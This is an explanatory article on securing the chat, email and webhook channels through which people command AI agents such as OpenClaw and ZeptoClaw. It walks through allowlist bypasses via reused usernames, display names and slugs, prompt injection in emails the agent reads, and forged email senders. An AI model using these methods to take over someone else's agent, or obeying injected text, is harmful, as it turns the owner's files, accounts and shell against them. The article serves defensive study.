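# Command-channel security for AI agents operated by chat, email and GitHub comments

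## How a chat message becomes a command

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or running a shell command, and ordinary software carries them out. Many people now send their agents instructions through Telegram, Slack, Discord, email or GitHub comments, and the agent does the work on another computer. A command channel is any messaging route through which text can make an agent act. Securing one means deciding whose messages count as orders, and for which actions. Anyone who gets a message accepted as an order can use the agent's files, accounts and shell without breaking into the machine that holds them.

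People controlled software by chat long before language models. On Internet Relay Chat (IRC), bots such as Eggdrop, which dates from 1993, took instructions from owners whom they recognized by nickname, host and sometimes a password. Anyone could take a nickname while its holder was offline, and strangers could share a host, so neither reliably identified the owner. In the 2010s companies began to run their servers by chat. GitHub's engineers wrote a bot called Hubot that deployed code when someone typed the right phrase in company chat, and the practice became known as "ChatOps". By default, Hubot answered anyone in the room, so room membership was the access control. Both kinds of bot ran only commands that a programmer had written in advance, whereas an agent built on a language model accepts any sentence and uses the model to determine what to run.

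OpenClaw is an open-source agent of this newer kind. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025, and it had several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before taking its present one at the end of January 2026. By early March its GitHub repository had 247,000 stars. Users install it on their own machine, connect it to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and talk to it through a chat app they already have. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against it between January 31 and April 15, 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts these by component. About a quarter, 119, concerned the component that receives messages from chat platforms.

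### From the phone to the shell

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent asks it over Telegram to free up disk space. The owner's phone sends the text to Telegram, whose servers attach the sending account's numeric ID and hold the message for the bot.

OpenClaw's *Telegram transports* describes two ways for a message to get from Telegram to the operator's machine. The default is long polling, in which OpenClaw keeps a request open to Telegram's servers to collect new messages. The alternative is a webhook, in which Telegram sends each message as a web request to an address that the operator has opened to the internet. With polling, the operator's machine makes the connection, so a stranger can reach the bot only through Telegram, whereas anyone who finds a webhook address can send requests to it. OpenClaw distinguishes Telegram's requests from forged ones by a secret that Telegram puts in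 a header, which is the only credential required on that route.

OpenClaw writes the message to a queue on disk before acknowledging receipt, and acts on it afterwards. A command can therefore run some time after its author wrote it, and a crash at the wrong moment can make the same action happen twice. During an upgrade, OpenClaw refuses messages from the old queue that are more than 24 hours old, to avoid executing stale instructions.

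An adapter, the part of the program that handles one platform, then converts the message into a common format. At about this stage, OpenClaw checks the sender against an allowlist of senders or conversations whose messages the operator accepts, though accounts differ on exactly where. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, place access control in a routing layer behind the adapters. Suwansathit and colleagues, who cite the source files, place it in the adapters and count 15 of them, each with its own access check. If they are right, a developer could fix a faulty check for one platform and leave the same fault in another.

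By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who messages the bot privately on most platforms receives a short code, and the bot does not process the message. The operator can add the sender by approving the code, a process called pairing. In groups, OpenClaw accepts only what the operator has listed. Groups usually also have mention gating, which means the agent responds only when someone addresses it by name.

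The gateway is a single long-running program that receives messages from all channels and passes accepted ones to the agent. It assigns each accepted message to a session, a stored conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, private chats all share one main session by default, while each group has its own. If the agent is already working in the message's session, the message joins the run in progress.

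If the text is a slash command, a fixed instruction such as "/stop", OpenClaw handles it in code, and only for authorized senders. It keeps a separate copy of the sender's raw text so the parser doesn't have to find commands in a prompt full of other people's messages. The request about disk space is ordinary prose, so it goes to the model.

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the remaining steps. OpenClaw builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends it to the model. The model returns text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with certain arguments. Here it might call the shell tool to list the largest directories. OpenClaw checks that the arguments have the right form, runs the command and sends the output back to the model, which may then request a deletion. Eventually the model writes a reply, which Telegram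 delivers to the phone.

Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, the shell command runs directly on the machine that hosts the gateway, with no sandbox and no request for approval.

### Whose authority the agent uses

That command ran with the operator's credentials, and would have done so no matter who wrote the message. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the operator delegated to it. OpenClaw's Telegram instructions warn that if the operator opens private messages to everyone, any Telegram account that finds or guesses the bot's username can command it.

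Computer security calls a program in this situation a confused deputy. The program has authority of its own, and someone with less authority induces it to use that authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Every program involved acted within its permissions, but nothing checked whether the user was allowed to write to that file.

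A chat agent is a deputy that can do far more than a compiler. Someone without an account on the owner's server cannot log in to it, but may be able to message a program that can. OpenClaw's maintainers say most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The chat window is in effect a remote administration console, though it looks like an ordinary conversation.

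### The decision rule

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorization determines what that sender may have the agent do. In chat, operators usually leave authenticating people to the platform. Telegram, for example, checks the user's login, and the gateway trusts Telegram to report which account sent each message. A webhook secret proves only that the report came from Telegram, so the gateway can't distinguish the owner from a thief who has taken over the owner's Telegram account.

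With that caveat, a gateway should carry out a command only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The event is authentic: it came from the platform it appears to come from.
2. The allowlist contains the sender's stable ID, an account identifier that the platform assigns and the user cannot change or hand on. A mutable name, such as a username or display name, is no substitute, although Telegram's adapter and several others once accepted one.
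3. The sender's role covers the command class. A role is a named level of authority, such as owner, operator or guest. A command class is a group of actions that need the same authority, such as reading, acting, configuring, approving or stopping.
4. The conversation is one in which the operator allows commands of that class.
5. If the action needs confirmation, a second and explicit approval before it runs, someone entitled to give that approval has given it.

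A request must pass every check before the agent acts on it. Suppose a colleague in a team group asks the agent to delete last month's backups. Telegram delivered the message and the colleague's ID is on the list, but the colleague is a guest and guests may only read, so the request fails. An operator's request would also fail if the group were open only to questions, or if deletions needed the owner's approval and the operator had pressed the approval button instead of the owner.

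OpenClaw's settings let an operator restrict who can command the bot. Its maintainers recommend numeric account IDs for a bot with one owner. Pairing admits a sender to private chat only, and a separate list in the configuration names the accounts that may use owner-only commands and approve shell commands. In groups, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the program checks the group allowlists before it looks for a mention, so an unlisted sender can't get in by replying to one of the bot's messages. If a channel's allowlist is empty, slash commands are effectively open to everyone on that channel, which an operator might not expect. An operator can prevent this by explicitly listing who may give commands.

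Roles also can't adequately separate people who do not trust each other, whatever the settings. OpenClaw's maintainers describe roles as guardrails for people who already trust each other, and tell operators to run separate gateways for people who do not. This is because an unsandboxed shell can edit files on the gateway's machine, including the configuration that holds the allowlists. A guest who can get arbitrary shell commands run there effectively has an owner's powers.

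### Checks in code and judgments by the model

An operator can enforce a condition in code or in the agent's instructions. Code can compare the sender's account ID with a list before the model receives any text, so the sender's wording can't affect the result. Instructions can tell the agent to obey only Alice, leaving the model to decide whether a message is from Alice and whether it is an order. Instructions take a minute to write and can handle situations nobody foresaw, but they also let the sender try to persuade the model, as researchers found when they put agents on Discord that judged for themselves who their owner was.

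Some models resist attacks better than others. Wang and colleagues ran 205 attack tests against OpenClaw and five related products. No data exfiltration attempts succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini, but 20% succeeded with Kimi-K2.5, as did about 29% of attempts to obtain credentials. The percentages are coarse because the 13 test categories average about 16 cases each, and both models are now old. Still, changing only the model changed the protection, whereas an ID comparison would have given the same result with either model.

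The gateway can determine the class of a slash command before the model is involved, but nobody can say in advance whether a free-text request like "free up some disk space" will lead to reading, deleting or both. The class becomes definite only when the model issues a tool call, so for free text the role check has to happen there, in code that looks at the requested tool and at who started the run. OpenClaw allows this with tool policies that differ by sender. A gateway that checks senders only when a message arrives skips the third condition for free text.

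Some systems combine checks in code with a model's judgment. In one mode of its shell tool, OpenClaw runs pre-approved commands directly and sends other eligible commands to a second model for review. The reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it, or refer it to a human. If the reviewer times out, fails, or refuses a third command in a row, the command goes to a human. Code enforces these fallbacks, but the model still judges the risk, based partly on conversation text that an outsider may have written.

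### Forbidden senders and forbidden text

A sender check cannot catch prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, the owner, who is entitled to give orders, tells the agent to summarize the morning's email, and one of the emails contains text addressed to the agent. The attacker needs no access to the command channel. According to OpenClaw's documentation, web pages, attachments and pasted logs can all carry such text even when only the owner can message the bot.

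OpenClaw separates trigger authorization, which determines who may start a run, from context visibility, which determines what surrounding text the model reads during that run. By default, the model sees quoted messages and thread history from everyone, including people who aren't allowed to start a run. An operator can restrict this context to messages from allowed senders. OpenClaw also labels this text as untrusted in the prompt, but relies on the model to act on the label.

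The repairs differ too. When a gateway accepts a forbidden sender, a comparison was wrong or missing, and a developer can correct it and write a test. Injected text involves no such comparison. Suwansathit and colleagues describe it as acting above policy enforcement. By the time the policy code receives a tool call, the model has already adopted the outsider's aim, and the call is well formed and comes from a legitimate run. It helps to limit what the run can read and do, or to require confirmation before risky actions. OpenClaw's default shell settings require no confirmation, so an injected instruction that the model follows usually faces no further check.

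OpenClaw's maintainers apply the same distinction to bug reports, closing those that show only prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, an access check or a sandbox. That is a reasonable way to run a bug queue, but it makes the advisory counts a poor guide to danger. Suwansathit and colleagues found 11 advisories about the text the model reads, compared with the 119 about message intake, and some of that gap may reflect what the project accepts as a vulnerability.

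## Telegram and other chat apps that matched names instead of account IDs

Until February 2026, an OpenClaw operator could let a friend command the bot over Telegram by adding the friend's username to the allowlist. This was a vulnerability because if the friend gave up the username, someone else could take it and command the bot. Vincent Koc reported the flaw, which is now catalogued as CVE-2026-28480. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every release up to 2026.2.13 as affected.

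### How a Telegram username passed on its access

Telegram assigns each account a permanent numeric ID, such as 123456789. A username like @alice is optional. Only one account can hold it at a time, but the holder can release it or transfer it to another account.

Suwansathit and colleagues compared the matching function before and after the repair. The old function first checked the allowlist for an asterisk, which admits everyone. If there was none, it looked for the sender's numeric ID, and then for the sender's current username, converted to lower case, with or without the @ sign. The maintainers fixed the flaw by deleting the username check.

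Suppose the operator had listed @alice, and Alice then changed her username to @alice_b. The old code would reject her next message, because the list contained neither her ID nor her new name. A stranger who registered @alice would pass the check. The configuration file would not have changed, so it would show no sign of the problem. The stranger would have to know or guess that the bot trusted @alice and wait for the name to become available, but would not need Alice's password.

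OpenClaw's developers had intended to accept usernames, so their tests passed without revealing the problem. One test sent a group message from a person whom the operator had listed by username and checked that the bot processed it once. The maintainers later renamed this test and changed the expected count from one to zero.

Deleting the username step also locked out every legitimate sender whom an operator had listed by username. The maintainers therefore extended OpenClaw's repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up each old username through Telegram and replace it with the numeric ID. This conversion requires the bot's Telegram token, and the advisory describes it as best-effort. The maintainers also added a warning about non-numeric entries to the program's security audit.

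The advisory does not mention that this conversion can authorize the wrong account, because a lookup returns only the account that holds the name now. If a stranger had already taken over @alice when the operator ran the command, the tool would write the stranger's ID into the list, and the stranger would keep access even after giving up the name. An operator who converts an old list should confirm each ID with the person it is meant for.

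People who still run the software under its old package name, clawdbot, have no fixed version to install, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026). GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026) shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the flaw as of March 9. The same record includes a statistical forecast from November that put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.24%.

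### Why the severity scores differ

Published scores for CVE-2026-28480 range from 5.9 to 6.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which uses a formula to calculate a score from an assessor's answers to a fixed set of questions. Under CVSS version 3.1, GitHub's advisory database lists a score of 5.9, while VulnCheck, the security firm that issued the CVE number, gives 6.5.

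GitHub and VulnCheck gave the flaw similar scores but rated its components quite differently. GitHub rated the attack as difficult, presumably because a username has to come free first, and assumed that the attacker needs some existing privileges. It rated the possible damage to integrity, meaning unauthorized changes, as high. VulnCheck rated the attack as easy, with no privileges needed and low damage to integrity. For a flaw of this type, the formula adds a term for ease of attack to a term for impact and rounds up to one decimal place. GitHub's ratings give 1.620 + 4.217, which rounds up to 5.9, and VulnCheck's give 3.887 + 2.514, which rounds up to 6.5. The scores are close only because VulnCheck's lower impact term offsets most of its higher term for ease of attack.

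Version 4.0 calculates scores differently, and both databases list 6.9 under it, with identical answers. GitHub's entry therefore rates the same attack as hard under one version and easy under the other.

No single severity score can be right for every operator, because the assessor has to assume what the agent behind the allowlist can do. The agent may only read out a calendar in one household and have an unsandboxed shell in another. An operator can learn more from the list of tools that an admitted sender can reach than from the difference between a score of 5.9 and one of 6.9.

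### The same mistake on other platforms

Nextcloud Talk is the chat service of Nextcloud, a collaboration suite that organizations run on their own servers. Each message includes the sender's permanent ID and a display name, which any user can change. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a sender if either one was on the allowlist. If the operator added the permanent ID "alice" to the list, anyone on the server could pass the check by changing their display name to "alice".

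This was worse than the Telegram flaw in two ways. Display names need not be unique, so an attacker did not have to wait for one to become available. The operator in this example was also vulnerable despite following the best advice available and listing an ID. A Telegram operator who listed only numbers was safe, because a Telegram username cannot consist of digits alone. Feishu, a workplace chat app from ByteDance, also had a display-name collision, according to GitLab's *GHSA-j4xf-96qf-rx69* (2026).

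Matrix is a chat network of independently run servers, where an account's stable ID consists of a local name and a server name, like an email address. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026), OpenClaw's Matrix adapter accepted display names, as well as local names without the server name. An account named alice on any server could therefore pass as the alice whom the operator knew.

On Discord, OpenClaw converted names into a simplified form, called a slug, before comparing them, so that small differences in spelling would not matter. GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) explains that different users' tags could produce the same slug. Under a typical rule that turns punctuation into hyphens, for example, "sam.lee" and "sam_lee" would both become "sam-lee". Unique usernames on the platform do not prevent this if the program removes the differences before comparing them.

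The maintainers' fix for Discord was less strict than the one for Telegram. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026), OpenClaw began to use a user ID instead of a configured name whenever it could look one up, but left the name in the configuration file. The security audit also began to warn about names in the configuration.

One of OpenClaw's adapters for Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging app, also matched groups by their changeable names instead of their IDs, according to Vulners' *GHSA-F5MF-3R52-R83W OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default*. If the operator's sender list was also permissive, people in a different group with the same name could reach the agent. Another flaw affected the separate list of people who may use OpenClaw's elevated mode, which runs shell commands on the host. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* attributes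 this flaw to matching that accepted broader identity information than the developers intended.

After the Discord repair, OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* made adapters for Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, Mattermost and IRC compare IDs by default, unless the operator turned on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The new default also covered email addresses on Google Chat, since a person's address can change. The maintainers also ruled out vulnerability reports that show only that an operator weakened a system by enabling a setting with "dangerous" in its name.

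IRC fits this scheme badly. Under the new instructions, operators list a nickname, user name and host together, a combination the instructions describe as stable. It is harder to copy than a nickname alone, but users can usually choose their nickname and user name, and the host may change when they connect from somewhere else, so none of the three is a permanent ID like Telegram's numeric account ID.

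### Names that turned into IDs at startup

The new default applied when a message arrived. It did not change a lookup that ran when the gateway started, and in June 2026 news outlets reported that this lookup had the old flaw on several platforms. Philip Garabandic, a security engineer at TikTok, found the flaw in the lookup.

The fullest account is VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, which summarizes an analysis on InfosecWriteups. It lists Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. For example, a company's Slack allowlist might contain "Dana Reyes". When the gateway starts, the adapter looks for an account with that name and puts its ID into the working copy of the list. From then on, it compares IDs. If a colleague had changed their display name to Dana Reyes before the restart, the lookup could pick the colleague's account.

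Every later check would then appear to work, because the adapter would find the colleague's stable ID on the list and accept the message. The colleague could change their display name back and keep the access, at least until the next lookup. The real Dana might be locked out, or might share access without knowing it.

The attack depends on a restart at the right time. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) does not mention the restart and reports that attackers needed only the name of one trusted user. The project's Slack advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), attributes the flaw to "mutable display metadata" without explaining when the match occurred. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, which reproduces the Discord advisory, uses almost the same wording and adds that a Discord global name could also match. The startup explanation therefore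 rests mainly on VPNCentral's summary, but it is plausible because OpenClaw's documentation had already described a startup lookup on Slack.

Garabandic found the flaws with AgentGG, a free scanner for which he is the lead maintainer. According to Help Net Security's *AgentGG*, the scanner gives AI agents sets of written instructions, each for finding one kind of flaw, and the agents read the code and follow its function calls before reporting anything. VPNCentral reports that the instructions for OpenClaw came from the project's earlier advisories. Only the set about names in allowlists led to findings, and it did so on all five platforms.

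IANS calls the findings "critical zero-days", a term for flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists. The label does not fit the public record for at least two of them. OSV's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026) gives June 12 as the publication date of the Slack flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) gives June 16 for the Discord flaw. OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, and the fixes had already appeared in versions numbered for early May. Both flaws are rated "high" on CVSS, one level below "critical". Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49027* (2026) credits the Slack flaw to "Philip", which connects it to Garabandic's work.

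| Platform | What could satisfy the allowlist | First repaired release |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | A display name, or a local name from another server | 2026.2.2 |
| Nextcloud Talk | A display name | 2026.2.6 |
| Telegram | A username, including one that had changed hands | 2026.2.14 |
| Discord | A different name with the same slug | 2026.2.22 |
| Slack | A display name | 2026.5.3 |
| Zalo | A display name | 2026.5.3 |
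| Discord | A display name or global name | 2026.5.7 |

The version number for Nextcloud Talk comes from a list of OpenClaw flaws on cnb.cool, which also gives that flaw a score of 9.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the Discord flaw from June 8.6 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under version 3. Telegram's flaw scored lower, at 6.9, but in all three cases the software accepted a name in place of an account ID. For Discord, the assessor assumed that the attacker needed an ordinary account but could do serious damage with the agent. The scores should not be read as a ranking of the platforms.

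IANS reports that the repairs enforce matching by ID. However, according to OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, operators can still list names, which the program looks up at startup and again when it first uses a changed policy. Direct matching on names remains off by default. The documentation does not specify which of Slack's name fields the lookup accepts, so an operator cannot tell from it whether a renamed colleague could still match an entry. Listing member IDs avoids this uncertainty.

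### What the 470 advisories can and cannot show

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by component and related the components to six stages of an attack, from first access to final damage. Five of the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They added the sixth for attacks that work by misleading the model.

The advisories arrived in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by February 16, another 150 followed in the rest of that month, and 247 more came by mid-April. The study compares the full set with a snapshot of 190 from February:

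| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | Full set, April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's network interface | 40 | 121 |
| Intake of messages from chat platforms | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for approving shell commands | 46 | 77 |
| Dispatch of the model's tool calls | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
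| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

Message intake had almost as many advisories as the gateway's network interface, but the network interface had more of the worst flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

The study's detailed findings about names come from the 35 intake advisories in its February snapshot. Of these, 13 were allowlist bypasses that involved changeable names, 10 were failures to verify webhooks, and 12 involved leaked credentials or outside content that reached the agent. The study gives no such breakdown for the other 84 in the April total.

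Suwansathit and colleagues attribute all 119 to "a single recurring root cause", the use of changeable identity fields. But 22 of the 35 advisories they read closely had some other cause. Changeable names were the largest group in the February snapshot, and later reports show that the problem continued. These figures don't establish that names caused all 119, or even most of them.

Two advisories can describe the same flaw. OSV's *GHSA-w7m7-3xcf-mp48*, about Zalo display names, is a withdrawn duplicate of another advisory. It falls outside the study's period, but a count of advisories can include one problem twice unless duplicates are removed.

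### Whether one shared check would have prevented the flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the repetition on the adapters' separate access checks, which were written without common code for deciding which field identified a sender. They recommend a single identity function that every adapter must use, and argue that it would have prevented all 13 allowlist bypasses. AISLE, a security company that reported the Nextcloud Talk flaw among others, similarly describes the allowlists and approval checks as different implementations of one question, whether the caller is authorized.

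The timing of the repairs supports this explanation. The maintainers stopped accepting Telegram usernames in February, but did not finish repairing the Slack, Zalo and Discord adapters until May. If all the adapters had used the same function, including for startup lookups, the February repair would have fixed every platform.

A shared function might not have prevented the flaws, because OpenClaw's developers had accepted names deliberately. The old Nextcloud Talk function had a separate result for a match by name, and a test confirmed that it worked. If the same developers had written one function for all platforms, they might have accepted names there too, and every adapter would have had the flaw. A shared function would still make the decision easier to correct once someone recognized it as a mistake.

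Having separate adapters also doesn't explain why flaws recurred within the same adapter. The maintainers fixed display-name matching on Matrix in early February, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026), an advisory dated July 2, describes another Matrix display-name flaw. The Discord adapter needed fixes for colliding slugs and later for display names.

The startup lookup better explains these later flaws. A shared function that ran only when a message arrived would have received the impostor's genuine ID, found it in the working list and accepted it. To prevent that, the maintainers would also have to control how entries get into the list, whether through the configuration file, a startup lookup, pairing or a repair command.

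The change that covered six platforms introduced one default and one name for the exception, but the adapters kept their own matching code. In the IRC adapter, for instance, developers had to pass the new setting to the matching function from several places. To limit the risk of forgetting one, they made the function reject bare nicknames unless explicitly allowed to accept them.

In the Nextcloud Talk repair, the maintainers removed the display name from the function's inputs and "name" from its possible results. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, whose compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together, so any remaining code that relies on a match by name now causes an error before the program runs. Developers could extend this safeguard to the whole gateway by giving stable IDs their own type. The compiler would then reject an adapter that compared a display name with the allowlist,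 although a developer could still label the wrong field as an ID.

### The case for names

Names make an allowlist easier to maintain, and they also help security because people are more likely to review a list they can understand. An operator who reads "alice, bob" can notice that Bob left the company last month, but can't tell that from two 18-digit IDs alone. When OpenClaw's maintainers replaced names with IDs in their documentation, "alice" and "bob" became "123456789012345678" and "987654321098765432".

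Finding an ID also takes some effort. Nous Research's Hermes Agent accepts only member IDs in its Slack allowlist. To get one, the operator opens a person's profile, chooses the full view, opens a further menu and copies the ID. This is a small job for an agent with one owner, but it is tedious for a team of thirty.

Names can be ambiguous even without an attacker. Slack's developer documentation warns that a channel shared by two companies may have a different name in each workspace, and advises developers to rely on IDs alone.

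The usual compromise is for the program to accept a name once, look up the account, and store its ID. OpenClaw's setup wizard can do this for Microsoft Teams if it has access to the company's directory. A good implementation shows the operator which account it found, does not pick one if several match, and saves only the ID, so a later name change does not affect access. The operator can keep the name next to the ID as a comment.

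The program should convert names to account IDs while the operator is present and has a particular person in mind. OpenClaw's startup lookup also converts names to IDs, but it repeats the conversion when nobody may be watching, so a correct entry can later become wrong. The Telegram repair command converts each name only once, but possibly long after the operator chose it.

If a program must continue to accept names, it can at least require operators to label them. In OpenClaw's settings for which tools each Slack sender may use, an entry begins with a prefix such as `id:`, `username:` or `name:`, so a display name that looks like an ID can't match an ID entry. The documentation recommends IDs for any entry that grants extra tools. The same caution should apply to entries that take tools away, because a sender restricted by name could escape the restriction by changing that name.

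### What a stable ID does not prove

A stable ID stays the same when someone else takes over the account, so even a repaired adapter would accept messages from a person who picked up Alice's unlocked phone or stole the login session from her laptop. The gateway also cannot distinguish between people who share an account.

After an account is stolen, the operator may have to stop the current run as well as remove the account's ID from the allowlist. On Slack, OpenClaw applies the new list to later messages without reconnecting, but a run that has already started keeps the policy it began with. For administrators whose Slack accounts are linked to an operator profile, OpenClaw checks the link and the role again before each privileged action, so removing either one ends that authority even during a run.

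An account ID may also come from a source that the gateway cannot verify. OpenClaw distinguishes "verified" Slack IDs from "asserted" ones. An ID is verified if it arrives over a direct connection to Slack or in a web request with a valid Slack signature. If another server relays the message, the gateway can authenticate that server but cannot check who wrote the message, so the ID counts only as asserted. A sender with an asserted ID gets no authority from a linked operator profile.

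Some platforms have no identifier as durable as Telegram's numeric account ID. OpenClaw's sample configuration lists WhatsApp and Signal users by phone number, and an iMessage user by email address. Phone companies reassign numbers after customers give them up, and an employer can give a former employee's address to someone new. Operators should recheck these entries periodically, as they would Telegram usernames.

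A permanent ID can stay on the allowlist after its owner no longer needs access. A contractor's Slack account may stay active for months after the work ends, and the gateway will keep accepting commands from it until someone removes its ID.

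## Email and webhooks whose sender can be forged

Telegram attaches an account ID to each message it delivers to the gateway. An email has no such ID, and the sender's software can put any address in the From line.

ZeptoClaw is a small open-source assistant that can take instructions by email. releasealert.dev's *qhkm/zeptoclaw* lists 640 GitHub stars for it, so it has far fewer users than OpenClaw. Before version 0.7.6, ZeptoClaw accepted commands from any email whose From line showed an address on the operator's allowlist. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026) credits Peng Zhou with finding the flaw.

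The project published its advisory on March 11, 2026. According to GitHub's *ZeptoClaw* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, the program took the address from the From line and passed the message on as trusted input if that address or its domain was on the allowlist. It never checked whether the message really came from that address. An operator who had listed only ceo@example.com was therefore exposed to anyone who could get a forged message into the mailbox. GitLab's *ZeptoClaw* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 6.5 and rates the attack as difficult, presumably because many mail providers would stop the forgery first.

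The advisory recommends adding a check, before the allowlist, for evidence that the domain in the From line authorized the message. It also recommends listing exact addresses instead of whole domains. It names 0.7.6 as the fixed version but doesn't describe the fix, and the email settings shown in ZeptoClaw's *Channels* include no option for verifying senders, so operators who upgrade should test whether their installation refuses unauthenticated mail.

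### The envelope, the From line and three checks

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope sender at the start of delivery, and other servers return undeliverable mail to it. The From line is part of the message, and mail programs display it to the reader. The two can legitimately differ, for example when a newsletter company puts its own address on the envelope to collect bounced mail and its client's address in the From line. The original mail protocol verifies neither address, so engineers later added three checks.

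The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the machine that connected to it is on the list for the envelope sender's domain, but SPF does not check the From line.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server cryptographically signs parts of the message and names a signing domain. The receiving server verifies the signature with that domain's published public key. A valid signature shows that the signing domain took some responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts. However, any domain can sign a message, even if the From line shows a different domain.

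Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) connects these results to the From line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current standard. If the domain in the From line has published a DMARC record, a message passes when at least one of these is true:

- SPF passed, and the envelope sender's domain is aligned with the From domain.
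- DKIM passed, and the signing domain is aligned with the From domain.

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, which nearly all domain owners use, requires only that they belong to the same organization, so news.example.com aligns with example.com.

The domain's owner also uses the DMARC record to ask receiving servers to apply a policy of "none", "quarantine" or "reject" to messages that fail. This policy is separate from the alignment setting, so an owner can require strict alignment and still request no action on messages that fail.

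### One forged message under different policies

Suppose an attacker who owns attacker.example sends the agent a message with ceo@example.com in the From line. The envelope sender is at attacker.example, and the attacker's server signs the message for that domain.

SPF passes, because attacker.example lists its own server. DKIM passes too, because the signature is valid. But both results concern attacker.example, which is not aligned with example.com, so DMARC does not pass. The policy at example.com affects only what the mail server does next:

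| DMARC policy at example.com | DMARC result | Likely handling by the mail server | Old ZeptoClaw, if it reads the message | Gateway that requires a DMARC pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Fail | Refuses it or sends it to spam | Accepts | Refuses |
| None | Fail | Delivers it if the spam filter does not object | Accepts | Refuses |
| No record published | No result | Delivers it if the spam filter does not object | Accepts | Refuses |

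Even a "reject" policy does not guarantee rejection. Herr and Levine forbid receiving servers to reject mail solely because of that policy, since legitimate forwarded mail can also fail DMARC. Without other evidence, the server should treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". By default, the mail server Stalwart records DMARC results but never rejects a message because of the policy. Owners of well-run domains usually start with "none" and read reports about their own mail, sometimes for many months, before asking for anything stricter.

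A mail server can deliver a forged message while working as intended. It decides whether a person should see the message, and that person can still be suspicious of it. An agent's gateway needs a stricter rule because it decides whether the agent acts on the message.

### Where the gateway gets its evidence

The gateway can verify a message itself or read the mail server's result in the Authentication-Results header. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) defines this header. The header is text in the message, so a forger can include one that reports a pass. The gateway can rely on the header only if it knows which server's results to trust and that server removes any incoming header that uses its name.

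*Email Sender Authentication* describes one operator's setup, which relies on the headers that Apple's iCloud servers add. Before the agent sees a message, a script looks up the trusted sender and checks that the DKIM signing domain is the one expected for that person.

OpenClaw's *IMAP email trigger* describes a feature that starts a run when mail arrives. By default, OpenClaw checks DMARC locally and requires both an aligned pass and an allowlisted From address. An operator can instead trust a named server's header, but OpenClaw may then accept a message that failed its own check if the header reports a pass. An SPF pass alone isn't enough unless the operator lowers the required standard.

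Some legitimate senders, such as an office scanner, cannot authenticate their mail. OpenClaw can accept mail from these senders if the recipient address contains a long secret token, which works only for particular senders. The token replaces the DMARC check and bypasses a rule that rejects messages more than 48 hours old. Anyone who learns the full address can forge mail from the scanner, so an operator should treat the address like a password.

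OpenClaw's sample configuration also limits what a forged message could do by sending mail to a separate agent that has no shell, file or web tools. According to a competing developer's page on OpenClaw's plugin site, another email package for OpenClaw accepts every sender by default and does not check SPF, DKIM or DMARC.

### Why a pass may not settle who wrote the message

DMARC authenticates the domain but not the part of the address before the @ sign. If example.com's mail server lets Bob put Alice's address in the From line, Bob's message can pass as Alice's. The recipient depends on the sender's mail provider to stop its users from impersonating one another.

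The CERT Coordination Center's *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (VU#517845, October 2025) describes how someone with a real email account may be able to forge the sender of a message that still passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The mail standards allow a From line to contain more than one address, and programs can interpret such a line differently. The user can write an ambiguous line in which the provider's server finds the user's own address, while the recipient's mail program shows only someone else's. The provider may then sign and send the message.

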